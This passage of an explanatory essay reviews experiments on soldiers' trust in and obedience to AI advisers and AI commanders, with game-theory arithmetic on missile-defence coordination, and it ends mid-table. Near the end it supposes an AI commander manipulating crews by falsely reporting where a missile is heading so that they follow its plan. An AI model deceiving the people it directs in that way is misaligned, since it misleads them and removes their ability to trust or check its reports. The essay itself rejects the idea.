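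A modern neural network learns to classify objects from examples, so there is no written rule an officer can read to see how it tells an airliner from a fighter. Investigators could still record the network's inputs and outputs and run it again with small changes, but they would find it harder to explain why it made a particular mistake or to predict which other aircraft it would get wrong. Written rules also fail in conditions their designers didn't foresee, as the sunlight on the clouds showed, but engineers can usually find the faulty rule afterwards.

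When current AI systems make mistakes, they often produce plausible but false outputs instead of failing obviously, according to Kahn and colleagues. Petrov's screen showed five launches but didn't explain why the United States would send so few. A language model might have produced an explanation, such as a limited strike meant to destroy Soviet command posts, and made the false alarm more convincing. It might equally have produced Petrov's own objection, or a reminder to the Vincennes crew that the plane was climbing and that an airline flight was running late.

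These older systems also had a much narrower job than an AI commander would. They tracked objects, classified them and sometimes fired, but they did not decide which parts of a city to protect or order a battery to move. A crew could sometimes check a classification against a second radar or a transponder. But if an AI told a battery to leave a hospital uncovered because it expected a larger raid elsewhere, no instrument could confirm at the time that the decision was right.

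## Do soldiers trust AI too little or too much?

Unlike accidents, experiments can show how often people follow bad advice from a machine or reject good advice. A researcher decides beforehand whether the advice will be right, gives it to many people and counts how many follow it. Surveys are easier to run with senior officers, but an officer who says she would trust a system might behave differently with a missile on the way.

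### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

One of the largest experiments tested the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Each participant practised five times with feedback and then played ten rounds:

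1. The participant looked at a picture of a military aircraft with some features hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it was friendly or enemy.
2. A teammate gave an opinion. The researchers described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and participants received no advice in about one round in nine. When they did receive advice, they changed their answers 23% of the time. They changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI if the adviser was well tested, but less often if the adviser was still in testing.

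Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who scored somewhat higher, then fell to 16% at the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for the highest scores is based on few people, though, because three quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum.

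These rates also count everyone who changed their answer, including people who accepted a correction as well as those who followed bad advice. So the curve shows who is more willing to follow an AI, whether or not the AI is right.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to future officers and looked at good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

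Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and experience with it.

Military education may explain the gap, but the groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers, and adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. The public also took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues think the timing matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology.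 They accept, however, that they can't prove training was the cause.

Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The matched public sample barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Calibrated trust should respond to testing as the cadets' did, although in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

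The cadets' general opinions of AI would not have predicted this. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many good uses for it, and their overall trust score was slightly higher. But they were also more likely to call AI dangerous, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, a claim the public tended to accept.

### When keeping an answer isn't distrust

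In the same experiment, cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These high rates may overstate algorithm aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting right advice whenever they kept their first answer, which a person can do for several reasons.

One is that the advice agreed with them. The number of rounds suggests that the analysis includes such cases. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is:

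236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The analysis covers 516 rounds. For the public, it covers 1,592 rounds, against an expected 1,560. If Kahn and colleagues had removed the rounds in which the adviser and the participant already agreed, both totals should have been much smaller.

This makes a large difference to the result. Random assignment should have made the AI right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. They kept their first answer in 229 of these, which is 89%. Suppose their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. In every 100 rounds with right advice:

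- In 77, the AI agreed with the cadet, so there was nothing to reject.
- In 11, the AI corrected the cadet, who accepted the correction.
- In 12, the AI corrected the cadet, who rejected the correction.

On these assumptions, cadets rejected correct advice in about 6% of all rounds with AI advice, not 44%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because cadets probably made more mistakes in the real rounds than in the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features. If their first answers were right only 60% of the time, they would have rejected correct advice in about 14% of rounds.

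Even a cadet who refused a correction may not have distrusted the AI. She might have thought it usually reliable but been sure she had seen the shape of the tail. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer. The measure is therefore weak evidence that soldiers trust AI too little, and the close match between cadets and the public doesn't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

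The experiment also leaves out one form of automation bias, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Here the participants always had an aircraft in front of them. In a missile raid, a crew that relies on an AI to point out every threat might not look for one the AI has missed.

### What makes officers trust a system

Cadets will not run a large headquarters for many years. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers closer to that job at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many of the country's future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers in October 2023, according to his article for the Modern War Institute.

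Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method also common in market research. For example, researchers might ask buyers to rate imaginary cars whose price, colour and engine vary at random. Because the features vary independently, the difference between the average ratings of red cars and blue cars measures the effect of colour. The method works even with small samples because each person rates several versions. Each officer in his study rated nine imaginary military systems that varied in nine features, which produced more than 800 ratings in total.

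They answered on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The table shows how much some of the features changed the average rating.

| Change in the imaginary system | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
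| Fully autonomous instead of sharing control with a person | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |

Civilian casualties affected the officers' trust far more than any technical feature did. Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia already had it. International regulation raised trust barely more than American regulation did (0.67 against 0.66), so the officers may have cared mainly that there was some regulation.

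The officers trusted systems that shared control with a person more than manually operated ones, so they didn't simply want less AI. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 on average, slightly above neutral, and systems with the most civilian casualties scored 0.47. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but this looks more like mild, conditional trust.

Part of the concern about autonomy may be about responsibility. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports that the level of autonomy had little effect on trust when a representative sample of Americans was asked specifically about reliability. People who think a machine will work equally well alone can still want someone to be accountable for it.

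Lushenko's article is about strategic decisions, but the officers read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a powerful enemy, not about an AI that recommended a strategy or gave orders to a general. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, and suggests that other researchers test this with strategic scenarios. His argument seems plausible for regulation but less so for precision, because 95% accuracy is easy to define for a system that picks out tanks but hard to define for advice to open ceasefire talks.

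Before they rated the system, the officers also knew how many civilians and soldiers it would kill or save. A real commander has to rely on a system before knowing the result, so the ratings may be a better measure of which outcomes officers want than of when they would follow a machine's advice.

### Approval without trust

Another of Lushenko's surveys came closer to the question of an AI commander. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lushenko (2023) describes an experiment with officers at the same two colleges. Each of four groups read about military AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, with oversight by either people or machines. A fifth group read a version without these details, and he used its answers as a baseline.

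Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8% below the baseline. Trust was 10.5% below the baseline when AI helped with strategy under human oversight. Officers' support for minotaur warfare, in which machines direct people in tactical combat, was about 6.5% above the baseline and significantly higher than their trust in it.

Lushenko calls this misalignment a serious problem and thinks officers may feel obliged to accept forms of war they dislike. But approval without trust can be reasonable. In the earlier twelve-missile example, a coordinator more than halved the number of missiles that got through. An officer who doubted the software might still vote to install it, because more missiles would get through without it. Her doubt would become dangerous if it led her to hold back interceptors during the raid.

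There is less evidence from allied forces. Lushenko cites a 2025 study of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College by Miron and colleagues. By his account, the officers based their attitudes to AI on largely the same factors as the Americans, for tactical, operational and strategic decisions alike. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, which covers surveys from 2023 and 2025, reports that students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if a person stayed on the loop. This is a fairly weak condition, since it doesn't require anyone to approve each action.

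Attitudes may also vary with age and rank. Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 American university students training to be officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point results, because the comparison here is with older officers, whereas the West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians of their own age.

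People whose comrades are in danger may be harder to persuade. The Modern War Institute article describes a 2017 study in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald looked at soldiers who direct air support for ground troops. When those troops were under fire, the soldiers trusted aircraft with a pilot on board more than drones. The drones had human operators too, so the preference wasn't only about whether a person was in control. Some drone operators disputed the findings.

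### Advice about whether to kill

The clearest evidence of too much trust comes from a laboratory game with a talking robot. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to imagine that they were flying an armed drone. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each of the 12 trials had the same steps:

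1. Eight images flashed by, each for about two thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians.
2. One image returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed. It had described itself as fallible, but the participants didn't know that its opinions were random.
4. The participant answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

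People reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and kept it 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to these decisions. People who thought it more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, which suggests they changed their minds because they thought it was competent, not just out of politeness.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Judging by these figures, people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it disagreed, so they still had some sense of when they had made a mistake. They were also less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies.

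Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. But the participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. Deferring to a machine can be sensible when one's own memory is poor, but they were wrong to assume, without evidence, that the robot's memory was better than theirs. The researchers did not intend the game as a model of real targeting, in which a crew would normally have some training and some record of the system's performance.

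### Labels that made no difference

An Australian experiment found no excessive trust in AI and no benefit from using it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

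The researchers varied details such as what the person carried. Some clips had labels like those of a commercial AI system that identifies objects on a screen, and some of these labels were wrong. Other clips had no labels.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. In one set of clips, trainees did much better when the stranger carried a rifle than when he carried a camera, so they made mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. With only 81 people, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

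Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. They also think that people may prefer what they can see for themselves, even when they believe a machine is probably accurate. The fuller report on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people are confident in their own perception.

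### Why the results disagree

Some of the gap between the studies comes from how the researchers counted. The 3.9% at West Point is a share of all rounds with AI advice, while Holbrook's 58.3% is a share of only the cases where people and the machine disagreed. The gap is still large on a fairer measure, which is how often people gave up a right answer when the machine contradicted it. They did so about 53% of the time in Holbrook's game and roughly 10 to 13% of the time at West Point, assuming the cadets' first answers were right between 60 and 77% of the time.

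Warnings don't explain the difference well. The Australian trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, but Holbrook's participants had also heard that the robot could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. Military training may explain some of the difference, because both groups that resisted bad advice were training to become officers. It is hard to say how much, because no experiment here gave soldiers and civilians the same task at the same time.

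People's own evidence is a more convincing explanation. The Australians could watch the stranger for many seconds, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept it (49 out of 100, against 66).

The same officer could therefore trust an AI too little and too much in one night. If she can see a drone on her battery's camera, she may ignore the AI's correct warning that the drone is friendly. If a missile is beyond her radar's range, she may accept the AI's mistaken claim that it is a decoy. How much she can see for herself would affect her trust in both cases, but it is a poor guide to the AI's accuracy.

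Like Holbrook's robot, an AI commander would often draw on sensor data that the crew couldn't see. Its instructions might also count as orders, whereas everyone in these experiments was free to refuse the advice.

The experiments were also short. Half the cadets finished theirs within 12 minutes, while a battery crew might work with the same AI for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A crew whose AI had been right for nineteen nights would have good reason to trust it on the twentieth, but might have stopped checking its work.

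## How does distrust change what people and an AI commander achieve together?

An AI commander can't fire an interceptor if the crew refuses to launch it, so its results depend on how many people follow its instructions. Whether they do depends only partly on trust. People obey instructions they doubt, and they may ignore good ones because they expect everyone else to ignore them.

### Obeying a rule that costs money

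In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey an AI when obeying costs them money. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, and one coin disappeared every second. They could press a button at any time and keep 10 cents for each remaining coin. A rule told them to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus sign. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost them $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody punished those who broke the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

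About half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest learned that another user of the same survey website had chosen it. Compliance was 64.3% with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% with the person's. Suri and colleagues conclude that any real difference is too small to matter.

Trust was not why the participants obeyed ChatGPT. Their average trust in the rule setter was slightly below the middle of the scale in both groups, and their attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed ChatGPT's rule. They also felt less close to ChatGPT than to other users of the website.

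Other people's compliance mattered more. Participants also said whether they would follow the rule depending on how many others did, knowing that this answer might determine their pay. If at most a fifth of the others complied, 43.7% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule, compared with 65.9% if more than four fifths complied.

In this experiment, disobeying meant pressing a button early for an extra dollar, which is very different from refusing an order that might get you killed. Officers can punish disobedience, which should make soldiers more obedient than these participants, but fear could make them less so. Participants obeyed a chatbot's rule as readily as one set by a human stranger with no authority, but that doesn't show they would obey a chatbot as readily as an officer.

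### Soldiers and cadets

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023), the experiment that most resembles taking orders in combat, tested only 14 people in a simulation of a tank crew's work. Five were ordinary students, five were students training to be officers, and four were serving soldiers. In each of 54 trials, they heard an instruction from a person, a small humanoid robot or an automated voice, then had 20 seconds to shoot by clicking a mouse or to hold fire. The researchers had warned them that instructions could be wrong.

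The ordinary students mostly ignored the instructions and decided for themselves. The soldiers and trainee officers waited for the whole instruction before firing, and the soldiers preferred to get instructions from a person. In one scenario, the technology told participants to fire a heavy machine gun with friendly troops nearby, and those with training recognised that they shouldn't. Training seems to have made people listen more carefully and given them better reasons to refuse.

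But four soldiers are too few to support a general conclusion, and the simulation was a PowerPoint presentation made for a university class. At least 93% of each group's decisions about whether to shoot were correct, whoever gave the instruction, so the task was probably too easy to show whether obedience helped. The paper also contradicts itself on workload, describing human instructions as both the most and the least demanding.

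*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes a much longer study, in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. At the end, the cadets read about an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The assistant then advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. After this advice, 48.8% of the cadets with the robot and 47.6% of those with the human changed their answer.

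The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. This time 55% of all the cadets changed their answer, all in the direction of the advice. Of the 30 who had changed their answer the first time, 16 returned to their original answer.

Several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet the robot's advice changed about as many answers as the human's. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because only 21 cadets had a human assistant and the true rate for such a group could plausibly be from about 26 to 69%. No group met the robot for the first time on the last day, so it's unclear whether the three months mattered. The cadets were also free to ignore the advice, so the study tested persuasion more than obedience.

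These experiments give little reason to think people will refuse an instruction just because it comes from a machine. The officers who told Lushenko they distrusted AI with strategy might still follow its instructions. But nobody in these experiments received an instruction that put them in danger.

### When three batteries ignore the plan

Even a little disobedience can make the result much worse. In the earlier example, twelve batteries faced twelve missiles, and each battery had one shot with an 80% chance of hitting. A plan that gave every battery a different target let 2.4 missiles through on average.

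Now suppose three crews ignore the plan and fire at random. The other nine still cover nine missiles, but nobody is assigned to the last three. Any given missile has this chance of surviving all three random shots:

(1 − 0.8/12)^3 ≈ 0.813

The average number that get through is therefore:

(9 × 0.2 + 3) × 0.813 ≈ 3.9

If every crew fired at random, 5.2 missiles would get through. So when a quarter of the crews disobey, the city loses just over half the benefit of coordination. Each of these crews leaves its assigned missile uncovered and will probably shoot at one that another battery has already covered. If the three crews held their fire instead, 4.8 missiles would get through, but the city would have three interceptors left for the next night.

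Disobedience can help if the plan is bad. Suppose faulty software sends two batteries against each of six missiles and none against the other six. If every crew obeys, the average number that get through is:

6 × 0.2² + 6 ≈ 6.2

This is worse than having no plan at all. If three crews from three different pairs fire at random instead, three missiles still face two planned shots, three face one and six face none:

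(3 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.2 + 6) × 0.813 ≈ 5.5

The table extends this to other levels of disobedience. In the last column, the first six crews to disobey all come from different pairs.

| Crews that ignore the plan | Missiles that get through a good plan | Missiles that get through the bad plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| 3 of 12 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 6 of 12 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| All 12 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

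When three crews disobey, 1.5 more missiles get through if the plan is good, and about 0.8 fewer get through if it is bad. Disobedience would do more good than harm only if the plan were this bad in more than about 66% of raids, and a city should switch off software that plans this badly that often.

The result would change if the same three crews could see which missiles nobody was covering and each took a different one. The bad plan would then let only 4.3 missiles through, and the crews would have no reason to abandon the good plan, because it leaves no missile uncovered. But the system would have to show them everyone's targets, because a crew that sees only its own instruction can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

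### How distrust spreads between two units

A crew can believe a plan is good and still ignore it because it doubts that the other crews will follow it. Suppose one missile is heading for each of two neighbouring batteries, and each battery has a better shot at the missile heading for the other. The AI tells them to protect each other. The table shows each battery's score for the result, with higher scores better.

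| | Battery B follows the plan | Battery B ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Battery A follows the plan** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Battery A ignores it** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If both ignore the plan, each takes the worse shot, at the missile aimed at it. If only A follows the plan, A protects B but is left unprotected. B is safe for the night, but it scores 3 rather than 4 because it may have lost a neighbour it needs tomorrow.

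Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will follow the plan. A's expected score is:

- 4*p* if it follows the plan
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* if it ignores the plan

Following is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be above two thirds.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, because neither battery gains by switching alone when both follow the plan or when both ignore it. They can therefore get stuck with 2 each even though both would prefer 4.

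Suppose each crew starts out 80% sure that the other will follow the plan, so both follow it. Then a rumour spreads that the AI misread a radar, and each crew's estimate falls to 60%. Following the plan is now worth 2.4 and ignoring it is worth 2.6, so both ignore it. Each crew sees the other ignore the plan, and their estimates fall further the next night. A crew that knows the rumour is false may still have to ignore the plan, because the other crew might believe the rumour.

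The coin experiment offers some evidence that people behave this way, since participants were more willing to follow ChatGPT's rule when more of the others did. Their compliance rate of 64% would fall just short of the threshold in this game. The game's scores are invented, so the comparison shows only that fairly high obedience may not be enough.

At least two changes would lower the threshold. If the AI made better plans, so that each battery scored 5 when both followed them, each would need to be only 50% sure that the other would follow. The threshold would also be 50% if a reserve battery gave a lone follower some protection and raised its score from 0 to 1. An army may find it easier to promise the reserve than to improve the software.

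A larger group may need much more confidence in each member. If a plan worked only when all eleven other batteries followed it, and they decided independently, each would have to be about 96% likely to follow it for the chance of full cooperation to reach two thirds. The city's defence requires less confidence than this, because one missing battery leaves only one missile uncovered.

Trust can't solve every version of the problem. If B cared only about surviving the night, it might prefer two shots at its own missile to one, and so score 5 when A alone followed the plan. Each battery would then do better by ignoring the plan, whatever the other did. In this prisoner's dilemma, the commander would need discipline or some other incentive to get them to cooperate.

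### Do people cooperate less with an AI?

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,905 people who played these games and three others for real money. In some cases, ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still kept the winnings. The table shows the results for three of the games. In the coordination game, both players had to pick the same option without talking to each other.

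| Game | What the figures count | When a person decided | When ChatGPT decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt | Players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Coordination | Players who picked the most popular option | 69% | 60% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that these changes reduced average winnings by 7.4% in the stag hunt, 3.2% in the prisoner's dilemma and 8.7% in the coordination game. These losses are modest, but a small drop in cooperation can matter a great deal near a threshold. In the game with two batteries, following the plan is clearly worthwhile if the other side cooperates 76% of the time, but barely worthwhile at 70%.

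The participants considered the AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people. Those who found its decisions hard to predict lost more. Experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. The drop disappeared when participants didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, even though they expected many players to hand the decision over to ChatGPT.

If a commander hid which orders came from an AI, crews might cooperate more for a while, but they would be unable to learn which of the AI's instructions to rely on. Crews who discovered this might start to doubt the human orders as well.

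In these games, though, ChatGPT replaced the other player, whereas an AI commander would write the plan and the other battery would still have a human crew. The experiment is therefore better evidence about crews who fight next to automated batteries or drones. For human crews under an AI's plan, it matters more whether each crew expects the others to follow it. The coin experiment is more encouraging about this, because participants expected, on average, 68% of the others to obey ChatGPT's rule and 67% to obey a person's. Suri and colleagues also cite experiments in which people trusted AI players with money about as much as they trusted human players, or more.

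They also cite *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people return an AI's cooperation less often than another person's. The experiment can't show this, because all 195 participants played against GPT-4, though the researchers had told them they might face a person. It does show that the AI's behaviour affects cooperation. When GPT-4 had to predict a participant's next move before choosing its own, participants coordinated with it more often and were more likely to think they were playing against a person.

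### Blaming the wrong machine

When a battle goes badly, people have to work out why, and they may end up distrusting the wrong thing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with 26 video game players. Each player commanded five aircraft in a naval battle that lasted up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's ship, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players saw their final score only at the end.

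The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI tended to recommend sending a group immediately. The offence AI recommended attacking early. After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late but didn't change their defence, which had hurt their score more.

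Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they infer it from what players changed, and a player might delay an attack just to keep some aircraft in reserve. The experiment also had no human advisers, so people might make the same mistake with two human officers. Finally, the players were commanders with AI advisers, rather than crews under an AI commander.

The crews around the city could easily face the same problem. Suppose one program identifies incoming objects and another assigns the targets. A missile gets through because the first program labelled it a decoy, but the crews know only that nobody received an order to shoot it. If they then ignore the second program's assignments, they will be rejecting the part that worked, and more missiles will get through the next night.

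Distrust might also spread from one machine to others like it. Earlier laboratory studies found that one unreliable component could lower people's trust in a whole system, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. On each mission, they watched four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was faulty on four of the missions.

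The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other drones, though it did increase their mental workload. The trust result is encouraging, but with only 13 pilots the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons wants other researchers to repeat it. The pilots also knew to look for errors and could see which drone was making them.

Distrust would be harder to contain under an AI commander. A broken sensor on one of four drones is little reason to doubt the other three. But if a single AI sends instructions to twelve batteries and one instruction is badly wrong, all twelve crews have some reason to doubt the instructions they receive. They could limit their doubt only if someone told them what caused the mistake. A fault in one battery's radar would concern only that battery, while a fault in how the AI recognises decoys would concern all twelve.

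### An AI that expects people to disobey

An AI commander can also distrust its crews. It could record how often each crew follows its instructions and plan accordingly, as human commanders do when they know a unit is unreliable.

Suppose the AI estimates that each crew has a 75% chance of obeying, and that a crew that disobeys will hold its fire. The chance that a single assigned battery stops its missile is then:

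0.75 × 0.8 = 60%

If the missile is heading for a hospital, the AI might assign a second battery, which raises the chance to:

1 − 0.4² = 84%

If it does this for the six most important targets, it has no batteries left for the other six missiles. This is the same bad plan as in the earlier example, although the software is working properly. If all the crews were willing to obey, the plan would let 6.2 missiles through, compared with 2.4 for a plan that trusted them. A crew that could see the whole plan might reasonably conclude that the AI was broken and stop obeying it, which would make the AI's low estimate come true.

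The AI might instead leave out the crews it trusts least. Suppose it wrongly distrusts three willing crews and gives them no target, so they fire at random. On average, 3.9 missiles then get through to the city, the same number as if those crews had refused to obey.

Akata and colleagues found an extreme case of this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

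GPT-4 is an old model, and defecting every time is the standard solution to a game with a known number of rounds, so a current model commanding a defence might behave differently. But the effect of that one piece of information still matters. A battery may fail to fire because its launcher jammed, the instruction arrived late or its government forbids that kind of engagement. An AI that records all of these as disobedience will stop relying on crews who would have followed its next instruction.

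An AI could also try to manipulate crews it doesn't trust. If it predicted that a crew would ignore a missile aimed at a distant district, it might report that the missile was heading for the crew's own position. This might work once or twice, but if the crew later found out where the missile had been going, they would have good reason to doubt every report from the AI, including the true ones. None of these experiments tested such deception.

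Predicting people's behaviour can also make cooperation easier. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players wanted to choose the same option but each preferred a different one. Its partner, another simple program, alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 could predict this pattern from the fifth round, but it kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers made GPT-4 consider its partner's next move before choosing, it started to alternate too.

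An AI commander could use its predictions in a similar way. If it expected a crew to insist on shooting at the missile heading for its own town, it could assign that missile to that crew and give the crew's original target to another crew. When all the missiles and batteries are alike, an average of 2.4 missiles get through with or without the swap. Real batteries differ, so the swap might mean a slightly worse shot. But a single crew that ignores the plan and fires at random lets about 0.6 more missiles through, so the swap could often still be worth making.

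## Can allies rely on an AI that another country or company controls?

A crew might trust an AI that its own army built but doubt the same software in a foreign headquarters. Each government in a coalition has its own secrets and its own rules for opening fire. One ally might accept that an AI defending a city is competent but suspect that it favours another ally's troops or neighbourhoods.

### Whose district goes uncovered?

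Suppose each of three districts faces four missiles a night, and the defenders can fire only eight interceptors a night. Each interceptor hits 80% of the time. A missile that gets through kills an average of ten people in the north, nine in the east and eight in the harbour, where one ally's troops live. The table shows the average deaths per night under three rules.

| Rule | North | East | Harbour | Total |
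| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise deaths | 8.0 | 7.2 | 32.0 | 47.2 |
| Leave each district uncovered in turn | 18.7 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 50.4 |
| Always cover the harbour, then minimise deaths | 8.0 | 36.0 | 6.4 | 50.4 |

The first rule saves about three lives a night compared with taking turns, but two thirds of the dead are in the harbour. The ally whose troops live there would see the AI leave them undefended every night, and couldn't tell from the assignments alone whether the software was minimising deaths or favouring someone else. The third rule favours the harbour, and only about three more people die each night than under the first, a difference that would be hard to notice when the results vary so much by chance.

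Asking who set the priority may not be enough, because the plan depends as much on the casualty estimates as on the rule. If the estimate for the harbour were eleven deaths per missile instead of eight, the first rule would cover the harbour and leave the east open. Those estimates might depend on intelligence that one ally won't show the others. The allies could still test for favouritism by rerunning the raid in the software with the nationalities swapped and checking whether the plan changes.

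### Data that allies won't share

An AI that coordinates the defence also needs detailed data from every battery. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) explains why sharing this data is harder than ordinary intelligence sharing. Allies usually give each other finished reports that leave out technical details about the source, but AI systems may need the raw images and intercepted signals, which can reveal what a country's sensors can and can't detect. A partner might also use the data for its own purposes. Turkey, for example, may have targeted Kurdish forces in Syria using intelligence that allies had shared for the campaign against Islamic State.

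Pooling data also exposes everyone to the ally with the weakest security, because an enemy who corrupts one country's data can mislead an AI that serves all of them. If each of twelve contributors had an independent 5% chance of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, which calculates a result from several parties' data without revealing any party's data to the others. Suppose three allies want to know how many interceptors they have left in total, but each keeps its own count secret. Each splits its count into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each partner.

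| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Secret stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
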